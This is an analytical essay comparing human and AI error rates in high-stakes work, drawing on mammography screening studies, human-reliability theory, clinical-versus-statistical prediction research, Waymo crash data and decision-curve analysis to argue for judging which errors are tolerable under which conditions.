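# Human error, AI error and the design of combined human–AI systems in high-stakes work

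## What counts as an error, and how errors are counted

Psychologists and engineers have studied human error for decades, mostly in places where an error can kill, such as cockpits, nuclear power plants and hospitals. AI systems now do some of the work in these places, and they make errors too. The natural way to judge such a system is to compare its error rate with a person's. An error rate is the share of cases decided wrongly, in a stated set of cases and under stated conditions. Much of the debate about AI in high-stakes work (work in which a single error can do serious or irreversible harm) relies on such comparisons.

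In breast cancer screening, the reader of a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) either recalls the woman for more tests or leaves her until the next round, which in the UK comes three years later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's mammography system with the first human reader on 115,973 past examinations from five UK screening services. Google's own researchers took part in the study. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women who turned out to have cancer, and the human readers flagged 43.7%. The AI also flagged more of the women without cancer, 5.7% compared with 4.8%.

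### What someone has to fix first

Swain and Guttmann wrote a handbook on human reliability for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the NRC's *Explanation of Some Basic Terms*, they call an error an "out-of-tolerance action", meaning an action outside the limits set by the system in which the person works. Narrowing the limits therefore increases the number of errors, even if nobody behaves differently.

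An action is an error when it falls outside limits that someone has set. The psychologist Marc Green illustrates this with lane widths in *Understanding Human "Error"*. A car is about six feet wide. In a seven-foot lane, a driver who drifts one foot from the centre has crossed into the next lane and made an error. In a twelve-foot lane, the same drift is ordinary driving. Green concludes that whoever chose the lane width also, in effect, chose an error rate. The same definition applies to an AI's output.

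In the mammogram study, the limits concern whether a correct flag must point to the tumour or only pick out the right woman. At the two services where staff had marked the tumours, the AI picked out the right woman for 61% of cancers and the right spot for 55%. Kelly and colleagues could not score the human readers this way because the readers had never marked their suspicions digitally. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) had marks from 1,258 human readers and a commercial AI, and scored them by breast and by tumour.

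The error count also depends on the reference answer, the verdict that counts as true. Kelly and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and counted 2,001 cancers. The screening round itself found 876 of these, another 336 came to light between rounds, and 789 were found at the next screen. Counting only the 876 raises the AI's score from 54.1% to 91.3%. But the service's human readers found all of those 876, so this count leaves out the cancers that everyone overlooked. Counting all 2,001 is stricter, and arguably too strict on both the AI and the human readers, since some of the tumours may have been impossible to see on the earlier image.

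The set of cases matters as much. Among women attending for the first time, the AI looks better than the first human reader overall, because it flagged fewer women (7.1% against 11.8%) and found about as many cancers or slightly more. Among women who had attended before, it found more cancers but also flagged more women. The European Society of Breast Imaging's practice recommendations, *ESR Essentials*, describe a similar split across sixteen studies. The AI systems did better than radiologists in reader studies, where radiologists read a selected set of images for research, but about the same as radiologists when compared with their past decisions on consecutive patients in ordinary screening.

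It also matters which humans the AI is compared with. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* gives separate figures for three radiologists reading X-rays of children with a suspected bowel obstruction. The radiologists correctly cleared 55%, 87.2% and 89% of the children without the condition, and the AI cleared 81.7%. The AI scored higher than the average radiologist but lower than two of the three, though those two differences could be due to chance.

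### One reader in a table

Errors are easy to count once the limits, the reference answer and the cases are settled. The table gives counts for the first human reader in the mammogram study, calculated from the published rates and rounded to the nearest ten.

| First human reader | Cancer within 39 months | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 870 | 5,470 (false alarms) | 6,340 |
| No recall | 1,130 (misses) | 108,500 | 109,630 |
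| Total | 2,000 | 113,970 | 115,970 |

A miss, or false negative, means saying that a condition or danger is absent when it is present. A false alarm, or false positive, is the opposite error. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the reader catches, here 870 out of 2,000, or about 44%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears, here about 95%. Prevalence is the share of all cases in which the condition is present, here 1.7%.

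These three numbers fix the error rate. Writing *p* for prevalence:

error rate = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Calculated this way, the error rate is about 5.7% for the human reader and about 6.4% for the AI. The AI's rate is higher even though it caught some 200 more cancers, because it also raised roughly 1,000 more false alarms. False alarms dominate the total because healthy women are so numerous. A reader who never recalled anybody would have an error rate of 1.7%, lower than either. Whether finding 200 more cancers is worth 1,000 more false alarms depends on how much weight one gives each kind of error, and both count equally in the error rate.

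Prevalence can also move the error rate while the reader stays exactly as good as before. Take the human reader to a clinic where one woman in ten has cancer, and the error rate goes from 5.7% to about 10%. The recalls, meanwhile, become more trustworthy: about half of the recalled women would have cancer, against one in seven in the screening study. (This assumes that sensitivity and specificity hold steady as cases become more common. For people that is doubtful, since, as Green notes, they tend to overlook things they rarely see.)

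In the NRC handbook, the probability of a human error is the number of errors of a given type divided by the number of opportunities to make one. Screening is unusually well suited to this calculation because every examination is an opportunity. In other fields, researchers often have only the errors that somebody chose to report. *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential report on patient safety from the US Institute of Medicine, describes a scheme in which 324 Australian family doctors reported 805 incidents. Researchers could not calculate a rate from these reports because nobody knew how many patients had been at risk.

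Most incidents also go unreported. In a study of 36,653 hospital patients cited by the Institute of Medicine, Classen and colleagues found 731 injuries from drugs. Staff had reported 92 of them. A human error rate based on incident reports is therefore not comparable with an AI's score on a fully labelled test, which counts errors far more completely.

### Errors, harm and blame

If an operator in a nuclear control room knocks over a cup of coffee and it lands on the floor instead of the control panel, the NRC handbook classes this as a "no-cost error". It still counts as an error, and it is worth acting on because the next cup might land on the panel. The psychologist James Reason makes the same point about everyday blunders in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is embarrassing, and working the wrong control in a nuclear plant can be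 catastrophic, but the psychology may be identical, with only the surroundings different.

Harm can also occur without error. The Institute of Medicine uses "adverse event" for an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which it summarises, examined more than 30,000 discharges from New York hospitals in 1984 and found adverse events in 3.7% of them. Reviewers attributed 58% of these injuries to error and 27.6% to negligence, meaning care below what could reasonably be expected of an average physician. So about four in ten of the injuries involved no error that the reviewers could identify, and fewer than half of the injuries from error involved negligence. The number of injured patients is therefore a poor measure of the number of errors, and the number of lawsuits is presumably a worse one.

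People nevertheless tend to infer the size of the fault from the size of the harm. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* calls this a "false symmetry". Managers, journalists and lawyers see deaths and assume a monumental blunder, when the cause was a commonplace lapse of attention. People also blame whoever acted last. Green attributes this to our sense of causality, which links an outcome to the event just before it, so we blame the driver rather than the designer of the seven-foot lane. By contrast, Reason (2000), in *Human error*, cites a finding that assessors judged about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance to be blameless.

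### Slips, mistakes and latent conditions

Researchers sort human errors by what the person meant to do. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 has made a slip. If a nurse forgets a dose and gives it late, that is a lapse, the equivalent failure of memory. In a mistake the action goes to plan and the plan is wrong: a junior doctor prescribes the standard dose of an antibiotic to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need a different one. (All three cases come from Reason.)

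People have a fair chance of noticing their own slips, because a slip conflicts with what they intended to do, but a mistake looks right to the person making it. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason adds that it is often unclear what the ideal plan would have been, so people may argue over a mistake even after finding it.

Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures build into a workplace, often years before anything goes wrong, such as too few staff, alarms that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of the people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. One hole seldom does any damage. An accident happens only when the holes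 in many slices line up for a moment, and this nearly always takes both active failures and latent conditions.

British railway data give this picture some support. Researchers found that a very large share of the cases in which trains passed a red signal occurred at a small number of signals. This points more to signals that were hard to see or badly placed than to careless drivers. An inspector can find and fix a badly placed signal beforehand, unlike a driver's next slip.

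### How AI systems go wrong

Current AI systems make four main kinds of error. Misclassification occurs when a system puts a case in the wrong class, for example when it marks a mammogram that shows a tumour as clear. Fabrication occurs when a system that generates text or images produces something that does not exist, such as an invented court ruling, in the same fluent form as a real one. Failure on unfamiliar inputs occurs when a system meets cases that differ from those used to build or tune it. Wrong action is the typical error of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software or equipment. For example, an agent may delete the wrong records and cause damage before anyone has reviewed its output.

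Kelly and colleagues encountered unfamiliar inputs themselves. Their AI gives each mammogram a score, and they had used images from 2016 to set the threshold above which it would flag a woman. From late 2023 they ran the system at two London services without letting its output influence anyone's care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines contributed to the difference, as did changes in the patients and in the human readers' habits. The team reset the threshold after about two weeks, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

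The categories from the study of human error fit these cases unevenly. The distinction between slips and mistakes depends on an intention, and a system that scores images has none. The distinction may make more sense for an agent that writes out a plan before acting. Latent conditions also apply to AI systems. A threshold that somebody tuned on 2016 images and left in place for 2023 is a latent condition, just as a badly placed signal is.

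### From Fitts's list to joint cognitive systems

Comparing people and machines item by item is older than modern AI. In a 1951 report on the future of air traffic control, a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts made eleven statements about what people do better and what machines do better. They wrote that computers were faster and more accurate at deductive reasoning, but that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, from particular cases to general rules. Machine learning has since made that last statement out of date. A designer who took Fitts's list literally would give each function to whichever side performs it better. The group was more cautious, and warned that no one could foresee what machines would later be able to do. It also suspected that people would be poor at monitoring automatic equipment, and asked for research on the point.

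Engineers continued to use Fitts's list for decades despite criticism. The critics' main complaint was that it treats the person and the machine as separate parts with fixed strengths. They argued that giving a function to a machine also changes the person's job, usually from doing the work to supervising it, and that this creates new ways to fail. One of these is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output or to miss what it did not flag. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed the alternative most fully in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005). They proposed studying the person and machine as a single unit, the joint cognitive system, and asking how well it copes with the demands of the work. Defenders of Fitts reply, with some justification, that this approach is hard to test and does not tell an engineer whether to automate a given function.

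This change of unit means counting the errors of the combined system, which consists of the person, the AI, the rule that joins their judgements and the working conditions. UK breast screening has long used a combined system without AI. Two people read each mammogram, and a panel settles their disagreements (at some services it reviews every proposed recall). In the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the first readers alone flagged 5.5% of the women and caught 7.54 cancers per 1,000. After the second reading and the panel, the services recalled 4.0% of the women and caught 8.03 cancers per 1,000. The combined system produced fewer false alarms and fewer misses, but required a second reader's time.

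## Is it a mistake to ask whether AI or humans err more?

Some critics think that a lower error rate settles much less than people suppose. Their argument has four premises:

1. An error rate is an average over certain cases and conditions, and the intended use may involve different ones.
2. Errors that count equally in the rate can do very unequal harm.
3. People built the safeguards around a job to catch human mistakes, and AI makes its mistakes in other places.
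4. Organisations seldom deploy the person alone or the AI alone.

The critics conclude that we should ask which errors are tolerable, and under which conditions. An error is tolerable for a stated use if somebody has accepted in advance its expected harm after detection and recovery. All four premises hold often enough to matter, but they mostly support a more careful comparison of AI and human error, and in some cases a plain comparison is good enough.

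### Averages and the cases behind them

A change in the mix of cases can change both error rates and whether the AI or the person errs more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gets 1% of routine cases and 20% of unusual cases wrong, while a person gets 3% and 5% wrong. If one case in twenty is unusual, the AI's error rate is just under 2% and the person's is 3.1%. If three in ten are unusual, the AI's rate is 6.7% and the person's is 3.6%. The person errs less than the AI once unusual cases exceed about 12%.

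A good reply is to compare AI and humans on the cases the system will actually face. The mammography team discovered its outdated threshold this way, by measuring at the two London services. Also, if the AI has the lower error rate for every kind of case, no change in the mix of cases can give the person the lower overall rate, provided that both face the same mix.

The reply works less well for rare disasters. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with road deaths. The US has roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in ten billion ends in a death. The best image models of the time misread about one handwritten digit in a thousand, and the standard test had only 10,000 images, far too few to measure reliability close to the drivers'. One commenter objected that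 drivers make many more decisions than that and can correct most of the bad ones with the next decision. If so, the death rate is low partly because drivers have time to recover from their mistakes.

The post also cited the long delay in deploying self-driving cars, but this example is now outdated, because Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week. But the measurement problem remains. Waymo had logged 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over that distance, too few for a precise comparison of deaths.

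### Unequal harm

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton gives the example of a dermatologist who judges 90 out of 100 moles correctly. Mistaking a harmless mole for cancer leads to an unnecessary biopsy, but if the doctor misses a cancer, the patient may die.

Errors that do unequal harm can still be compared by giving each kind a weight and comparing the weighted totals. The mammography AI, which finds 200 extra cancers and raises 1,000 extra false alarms, comes out ahead if a miss counts for more than about five false alarms. But somebody has to choose the weights, and weights that suit one job may not suit another. Debevoise & Plimpton point out that a breast biopsy is more invasive, painful and costly than shaving off a mole. A skin cancer AI and a breast cancer AI with the same numbers of misses and false alarms could therefore deserve different verdicts. The choice of weights stops mattering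 only when one side makes fewer errors of both kinds.

### Safeguards built for people

Hospital staff write on the correct limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes if they do the same task for too long. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that such safeguards work because human mistakes follow a familiar pattern. People err at the edges of their knowledge, their mistakes cluster and get worse with tiredness, and those who don't know something will often say so. Language models, by contrast, err at seemingly random moments and across all subjects, and they sound just as confident when they are wrong. A hospital that relies on junior doctors to call a senior when they are unsure therefore can't rely on a model to do the same.

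Schneier and Sanders mention some evidence against a sharp divide. A model's answer can change with the wording of the question, but so can people's answers in an opinion poll. Some models miss information in the middle of a long document, and some can be manipulated with the same tricks that con artists use on people. The essay also describes the language models of early 2025, which developers have since replaced with far stronger ones. Its description of errors as scattered evenly over everything is probably its most dated part. The premise doesn't depend on that description, however, because AI errors can be regular and still fall where existing safeguards are thin.

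A more serious objection is that safeguards change. *"Human error" means they don't understand how the system worked* (2023), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, describes reliable systems as full of mechanisms that guard against the mistakes people regularly make. Many of these mechanisms evolved without anyone designing or noticing them. Workplaces will presumably develop similar defences against AI mistakes. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking an AI the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a human employee would find intolerable.

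So the premise may be most accurate in the first years after an AI system arrives. The premise also applies to the human side of the comparison. As a commenter on alyssavance's post pointed out, surgery used to be much deadlier, and today's low death rate reflects better tools, procedures and training as well as the surgeon. A hospital that replaced the surgeon and kept everything else could not assume its old safeguards would work as well.

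### Who is actually deciding

When several judges share a decision, as they do in UK breast screening, the joint error rate depends partly on whether they get the same cases wrong. Suppose a doctor and an AI each get 10% of cases wrong. If they are the same cases, adding the AI gains nothing. If there is no overlap, at least one of the two is right every time, and the hospital needs only a good way of telling which. Researchers call the degree of overlap "error correlation". Experiments on human–AI teams have found both gains and losses in performance.

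People still play a part in some jobs that a machine appears to do alone, such as driving a robotaxi. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, as saying that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes". Remote staff can step in when a car runs into trouble. Waymo's crash rate therefore reflects a combined system of cars, remote staff and rules about where the cars may drive.

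The combined rate is still the right one to compare with human drivers' when a city is choosing between ordinary taxis and Waymo's, because the city would get the remote staff along with the cars. It shouldn't be used to predict how the same software would do without the remote staff.

### Meehl and the case for the plain comparison

The best defence of comparing error rates comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and statistical rules had predicted the same kinds of outcome, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or a student would do well in training. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) extended the review to 136 studies, in which the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The rules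 clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clearly lost in 6% to 16%.

These results came from simple comparisons, which were worth making because they showed that a cheap formula could often replace an expensive expert judgement without losing accuracy. This is partly because a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while an expert may not.

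It seems natural to let the expert correct the rule, and Meehl gave an example in which this would clearly help. A formula predicts very successfully whether a man will go to the cinema each week, but this week he has broken his leg. The formula takes no account of broken legs because they are so rare, so anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula.

In practice, experts tend to see too many exceptions to statistical rules. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians used test scores to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction. A statistical rule classified 83% of new cases correctly, while inexperienced clinicians managed 63% and experienced ones 58%. When the researchers also gave them the rule's answers, the inexperienced clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%, but both groups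 would have done better by following the rule every time.

People may override a model partly because they have watched it fail. The World Economic Forum (2021) summarises five experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which participants chose whether a monetary reward would depend on their own predictions, another person's or a model's. Participants tended to favour the model when they knew only the overall record, but were less likely to choose it after seeing it make errors.

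This literature is strong evidence that comparing error rates is not simply a mistake, but its results apply only partly to modern AI. Most of the rules studied used a few known inputs, so anyone could read the formula and see what it left out. Nobody can do that with a large neural network, which makes it harder to anticipate broken-leg cases, where a rare fact the model doesn't account for makes its prediction wrong. Most of the studies also measured overall accuracy and did not measure which errors did the most harm.

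Comparing how often AI and humans err is enough to choose between them when one side will make the whole decision, the test cases resemble the real ones, and that side does better in every class of case. If it also makes fewer misses and fewer false alarms, it remains the better choice whatever the mix of cases and however the two kinds of error are weighted.

### Waymo on streets and freeways

Waymo comes close to meeting these conditions. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By its own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers), and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The company counts every such crash regardless of fault, and breaks down the injury crashes by type.

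| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
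| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes of every type in the table, and all nine differences are statistically significant. But there are reasons to think the 82% reduction is somewhat too high. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction would be roughly 74%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

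The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Replacing a sober taxi driver may therefore bring a smaller safety gain, and Waymo knows of no public data that would settle this. Reimer adds that the software keeps changing, so many of the recorded miles were driven by older versions.

Independent researchers have found a similar gap. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, compared Waymo's crashes with police records. It covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only the kind that people would normally report to the police. Lewinsky, in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, reports that they also had 81% fewer injury crashes.

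The results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin it was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo did not open to the public there until 2025, so the Austin sample was probably small. By Waymo's own later count, its cars had 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin and 90% fewer in San Francisco. San Francisco was one of Waymo's weaker cities in the first analysis and its best in the second because the two cover different years and different kinds of crash.

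On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101, but it paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Its cars kept operating on city streets.

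The crash figures and the ban don't contradict each other, because they concern different roads. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure can't show how the cars compare with people there. It is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on ordinary city streets in the places where they operate. The corrections above reduce this advantage but don't come near to reversing it. For a city deciding whether to allow the cars on those streets, the simple comparison with human drivers answers most of the question.

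The ban shows that Waymo had a specific failure and had not fixed it. The company had paused freeway rides in May, and its recall report in June described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. After it made changes and resumed the rides, cars drove into a closure again. Three of them did so on the same day, which suggests that the errors were correlated, as one would expect when the same software drives every car.

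The ban does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. People drive into roadworks too, and nobody can make the comparison without knowing how often they do. The DMV could act without that comparison because it decided that this error was intolerable under these conditions. It wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

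The incidents fit the weaker version of Schneier and Sanders's argument. A line of patrol cars slowing traffic is a signal meant for human drivers, and most people understand it the first time they see it. But city streets are also full of such signals, and Waymo's cars do better than people there. So an AI will not necessarily do badly at a job designed around people.

### "Humans make mistakes too"

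People often defend an AI system by pointing out that humans make mistakes too. Miessler (2025) uses this defence in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans* to answer the complaint that an AI's output varies from one attempt to the next. Miessler argues that 100 security experts would give massively different answers about how to carry out a security assessment, and that ten assessments of the same target by one expert would also vary massively.

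This is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection. But it is an incomplete reason to deploy a system, because it leaves out how often each side errs, how badly, and who would notice. Matching people may also be too low a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still "an unlivable standard". Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

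The technology writer Om Malik started an argument about this defence in April 2026 with *Human error is ok machine madness is a no no why* (Malik, 2026), which discussed three recent security failures that had all been attributed to human error. In one of them, Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of internal code. Malik asked why we "forgive human error as if it were weather" and treat machine error as heresy. Part of the answer came from psychological studies, which have found that people expect machines to perform consistently and judge them more harshly when they fail, and that blame and forgiveness both depend on seeing an agent with intentions.

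Malik also argued that every major outage traces back to a human decision or lapse. Even if this is true, it is weak evidence about whether people or AI systems err more. People have built and run nearly all of this software, so nearly all of its failures would trace back to people even if they were extremely good at the work.

Courtney Nash of the Resilience in Software Foundation and John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy, are resilience engineers, who study how complex systems keep working despite failures. They told Malik that the premise itself was wrong and that the research cited for it supported the opposite conclusion. As Malik explains their view in *What's wrong in my thinking about Errors?* (2026), organisations do not really forgive human error. They use the phrase "human error" to close the investigation, usually by scapegoating the operator and leaving the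 wider causes unaddressed. In *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, a post on his blog Kitchen Soap, Allspaw writes that a single root cause is attractive because it is easy to explain and leaves just one thing to fix.

Malik conceded much of this but still found the original premise "real and relevant". A reader who had investigated mining accidents added that "the worker put an arm in the machine" was never an acceptable finding. Investigators had to ask whether the guard was missing or damaged, or whether workers had removed it because it made the job too difficult.

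Both sides may be right, because the psychological studies concern how people react to a failure, while the engineers are concerned with what organisations do about it afterwards. But the engineers' point matters more for comparing error rates. When a latent condition such as a missing guard contributes to an accident, the "human error rate" partly measures the workplace, and an AI system put into the same workplace may inherit the same problem. "AI error" could also become a convenient reason to stop investigating. In Waymo's case, stopping there would leave unexplained why the company's earlier changes failed to keep its cars out of construction zones.

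### When the machine disagrees

Some people make the opposite assumption, that the machine is wrong whenever it disagrees with a person. Debevoise & Plimpton find this assumption in regulations that require human review to catch "algorithmic errors". Where there is a right answer, the assumption can harm people. Suppose a doctor and an AI both examine 1,000 moles, 100 of them cancerous, and each judges 90% of the cancerous moles and 90% of the harmless ones correctly, with independent errors. If the doctor's view always prevails, ten cancers go undetected and 90 patients have unnecessary biopsies. If either can order a biopsy, one cancer goes undetected and 171 patients have unnecessary biopsies. The total number of errors rises from 100 to 172, but nine more patients have their cancer found.

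In other cases there is no right answer to check against. If a banker rejects a loan that an AI would have approved, nobody will learn whether the customer would have repaid it. Calling the AI's decision an error treats the banker's opinion as the right answer. By that standard the AI could never do better than the banker, however good it was.

It would be just as careless to assume that the machine is right because it makes fewer errors on average. Sometimes the person knows a decisive fact that the machine was not given. An organisation can find out how often this happens by recording each override, the reason for it and, where possible, the outcome. If most overrides turn out to be wrong, as they did for the clinicians who were shown the rule's answers, reviewers should need a stronger reason to overrule the machine.

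## Which errors are tolerable, and under which conditions

To weigh errors by the harm they do, a hospital has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. It can then work out how strong a suspicion should be before a doctor acts on it, and which of two readers will do less harm. A miss is also more tolerable if a colleague is likely to notice it the next day, and less so if the same fault affects every hospital in the country.

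### When to act on a suspicion

Suppose a scan suggests a disease with probability *p*. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss: the extra harm to a patient who has the disease if the doctor does nothing. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm: the harm to a healthy patient if the doctor acts. Acting does harm only if the patient is healthy, so its expected loss (the harm multiplied by its probability) is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The expected loss from doing nothing is *p* × C_FN. The doctor should therefore act when

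*p* × C_FN ≥ (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A patient with a 25% risk should therefore have the procedure, even though three out of four such patients don't have cancer.

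C_FN is the difference that acting now would have made, not the harm of the disease itself, so it is small if treatment works just as well a year later. The ratio also depends on who is judging. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, which derives the same threshold, describes it as typically subjective and varying between clinicians and between patients.

### Two readers and 10,000 scans

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 scans, 100 show disease. Reader A has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Reader B has 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Either reader could be a person or an AI.

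| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Disease found | 90 | 70 |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 495 | 198 |
| All errors | 505 | 228 |

Reader A makes more than twice as many errors as the other reader. A has 20 fewer misses but 297 more false alarms, or about 15 more false alarms for each miss avoided. A therefore does less harm if a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

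The break-even point depends on how common the disease is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 scans showed disease, A would have 200 fewer misses than B and 270 more false alarms, so A would be the better reader if a miss was more than 1.35 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital could therefore be right to prefer B for screening healthy people and A for patients whom a doctor has already referred with symptoms.

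Net benefit puts this comparison on a single scale. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in 2006 because the usual statistical measures say little about clinical value, and full decision analyses are too unwieldy for routine use. The formula counts the patients whose disease the reader finds and subtracts the false alarms, after scaling them down by their relative cost:

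net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p*ₜ is the action threshold, so the last factor equals C_FP/C_FN. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, A's score per 10,000 scans is 90 − 495/20, or about 65, and B's is about 60. If a miss is 10 times as bad, A scores about 41 and B about 50. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea, which is older than its name, to a formula by Peirce, who weighed the profit from correct alarms against the loss from false ones.

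Vickers and Elkin's method also compares each reader with two policies, treating everybody and treating nobody. For the two readers above, the best choice changes three times as misses become more serious.

| A miss is as bad as | Least harmful policy |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 false alarms | Recall nobody |
| 3 to 15 false alarms | Reader B |
| 15 to 940 false alarms | Reader A |
| More than 940 false alarms | Recall everybody |

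A decision curve graphs the same information, with the threshold along the bottom and a line for each policy. It is useful in practice because people don't have to agree on an exact ratio. Two doctors who put the ratio at 30 and 300 would both choose Reader A.

The method can also settle cases where conventional measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One was better at ranking men with cancer above men without it, but its probabilities were somewhat inaccurate. Doctors can choose between the models by comparing their net benefit, which, unlike the conventional measures, reflects what would happen if doctors acted on each.

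Patients may accept many more false alarms to avoid a missed cancer than a hospital would. For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024), Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues interviewed 16 women attending breast screening at a Stockholm hospital that was trying out an AI as an additional reader. The women wanted the AI to be very sensitive and said they preferred the worry of extra recalls to an overlooked cancer. However, 13 of the 16 had never been recalled, and those who had been recalled or had reported a lump described the experience as very stressful.

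Sensitivity also has a practical limit. The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but each one can make the next warning less useful. *AI Mismatches* (2025) attributes the failure of a widely known sepsis model partly to its many false alarms, which led to alert fatigue, where staff saw so many warnings that they stopped responding properly. Past a certain point, a more sensitive setting may therefore lead to more missed patients.

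### What makes the same error better or worse

The costs so far describe errors that run their course. In practice, someone may catch an error and put it right. If *c* is the chance of catching it in time, *H* the harm if nobody does and *R* the cost of recovery, then

expected harm = error rate × [(1 − *c*) × *H* + *c* × *R*]

Take two prescribing systems, with invented numbers. One gets 1% of doses wrong, and a pharmacist catches 95% of the wrong ones. The other gets only 0.2% wrong, but nobody checks it. Wrong doses reach 0.05% of patients under the first system and 0.2% under the second. The system with five times as many errors harms a quarter as many people. (The pharmacist's time is not free, and checking can cost more than it saves.)

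Whether an error can be undone often depends on what people have done because of it before it is caught. A hospital in Copenhagen introduced an AI that graded arthritis in knee X-rays, and it got the very first patient wrong for no obvious reason. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, report that specialists later read all the X-rays, so a wrong grade would normally cause some delay. But if the same misreading led to unnecessary keyhole surgery on the knee, the operation could not be undone. A hospital could reasonably let the AI sort the waiting list but forbid surgery based on its grade alone.

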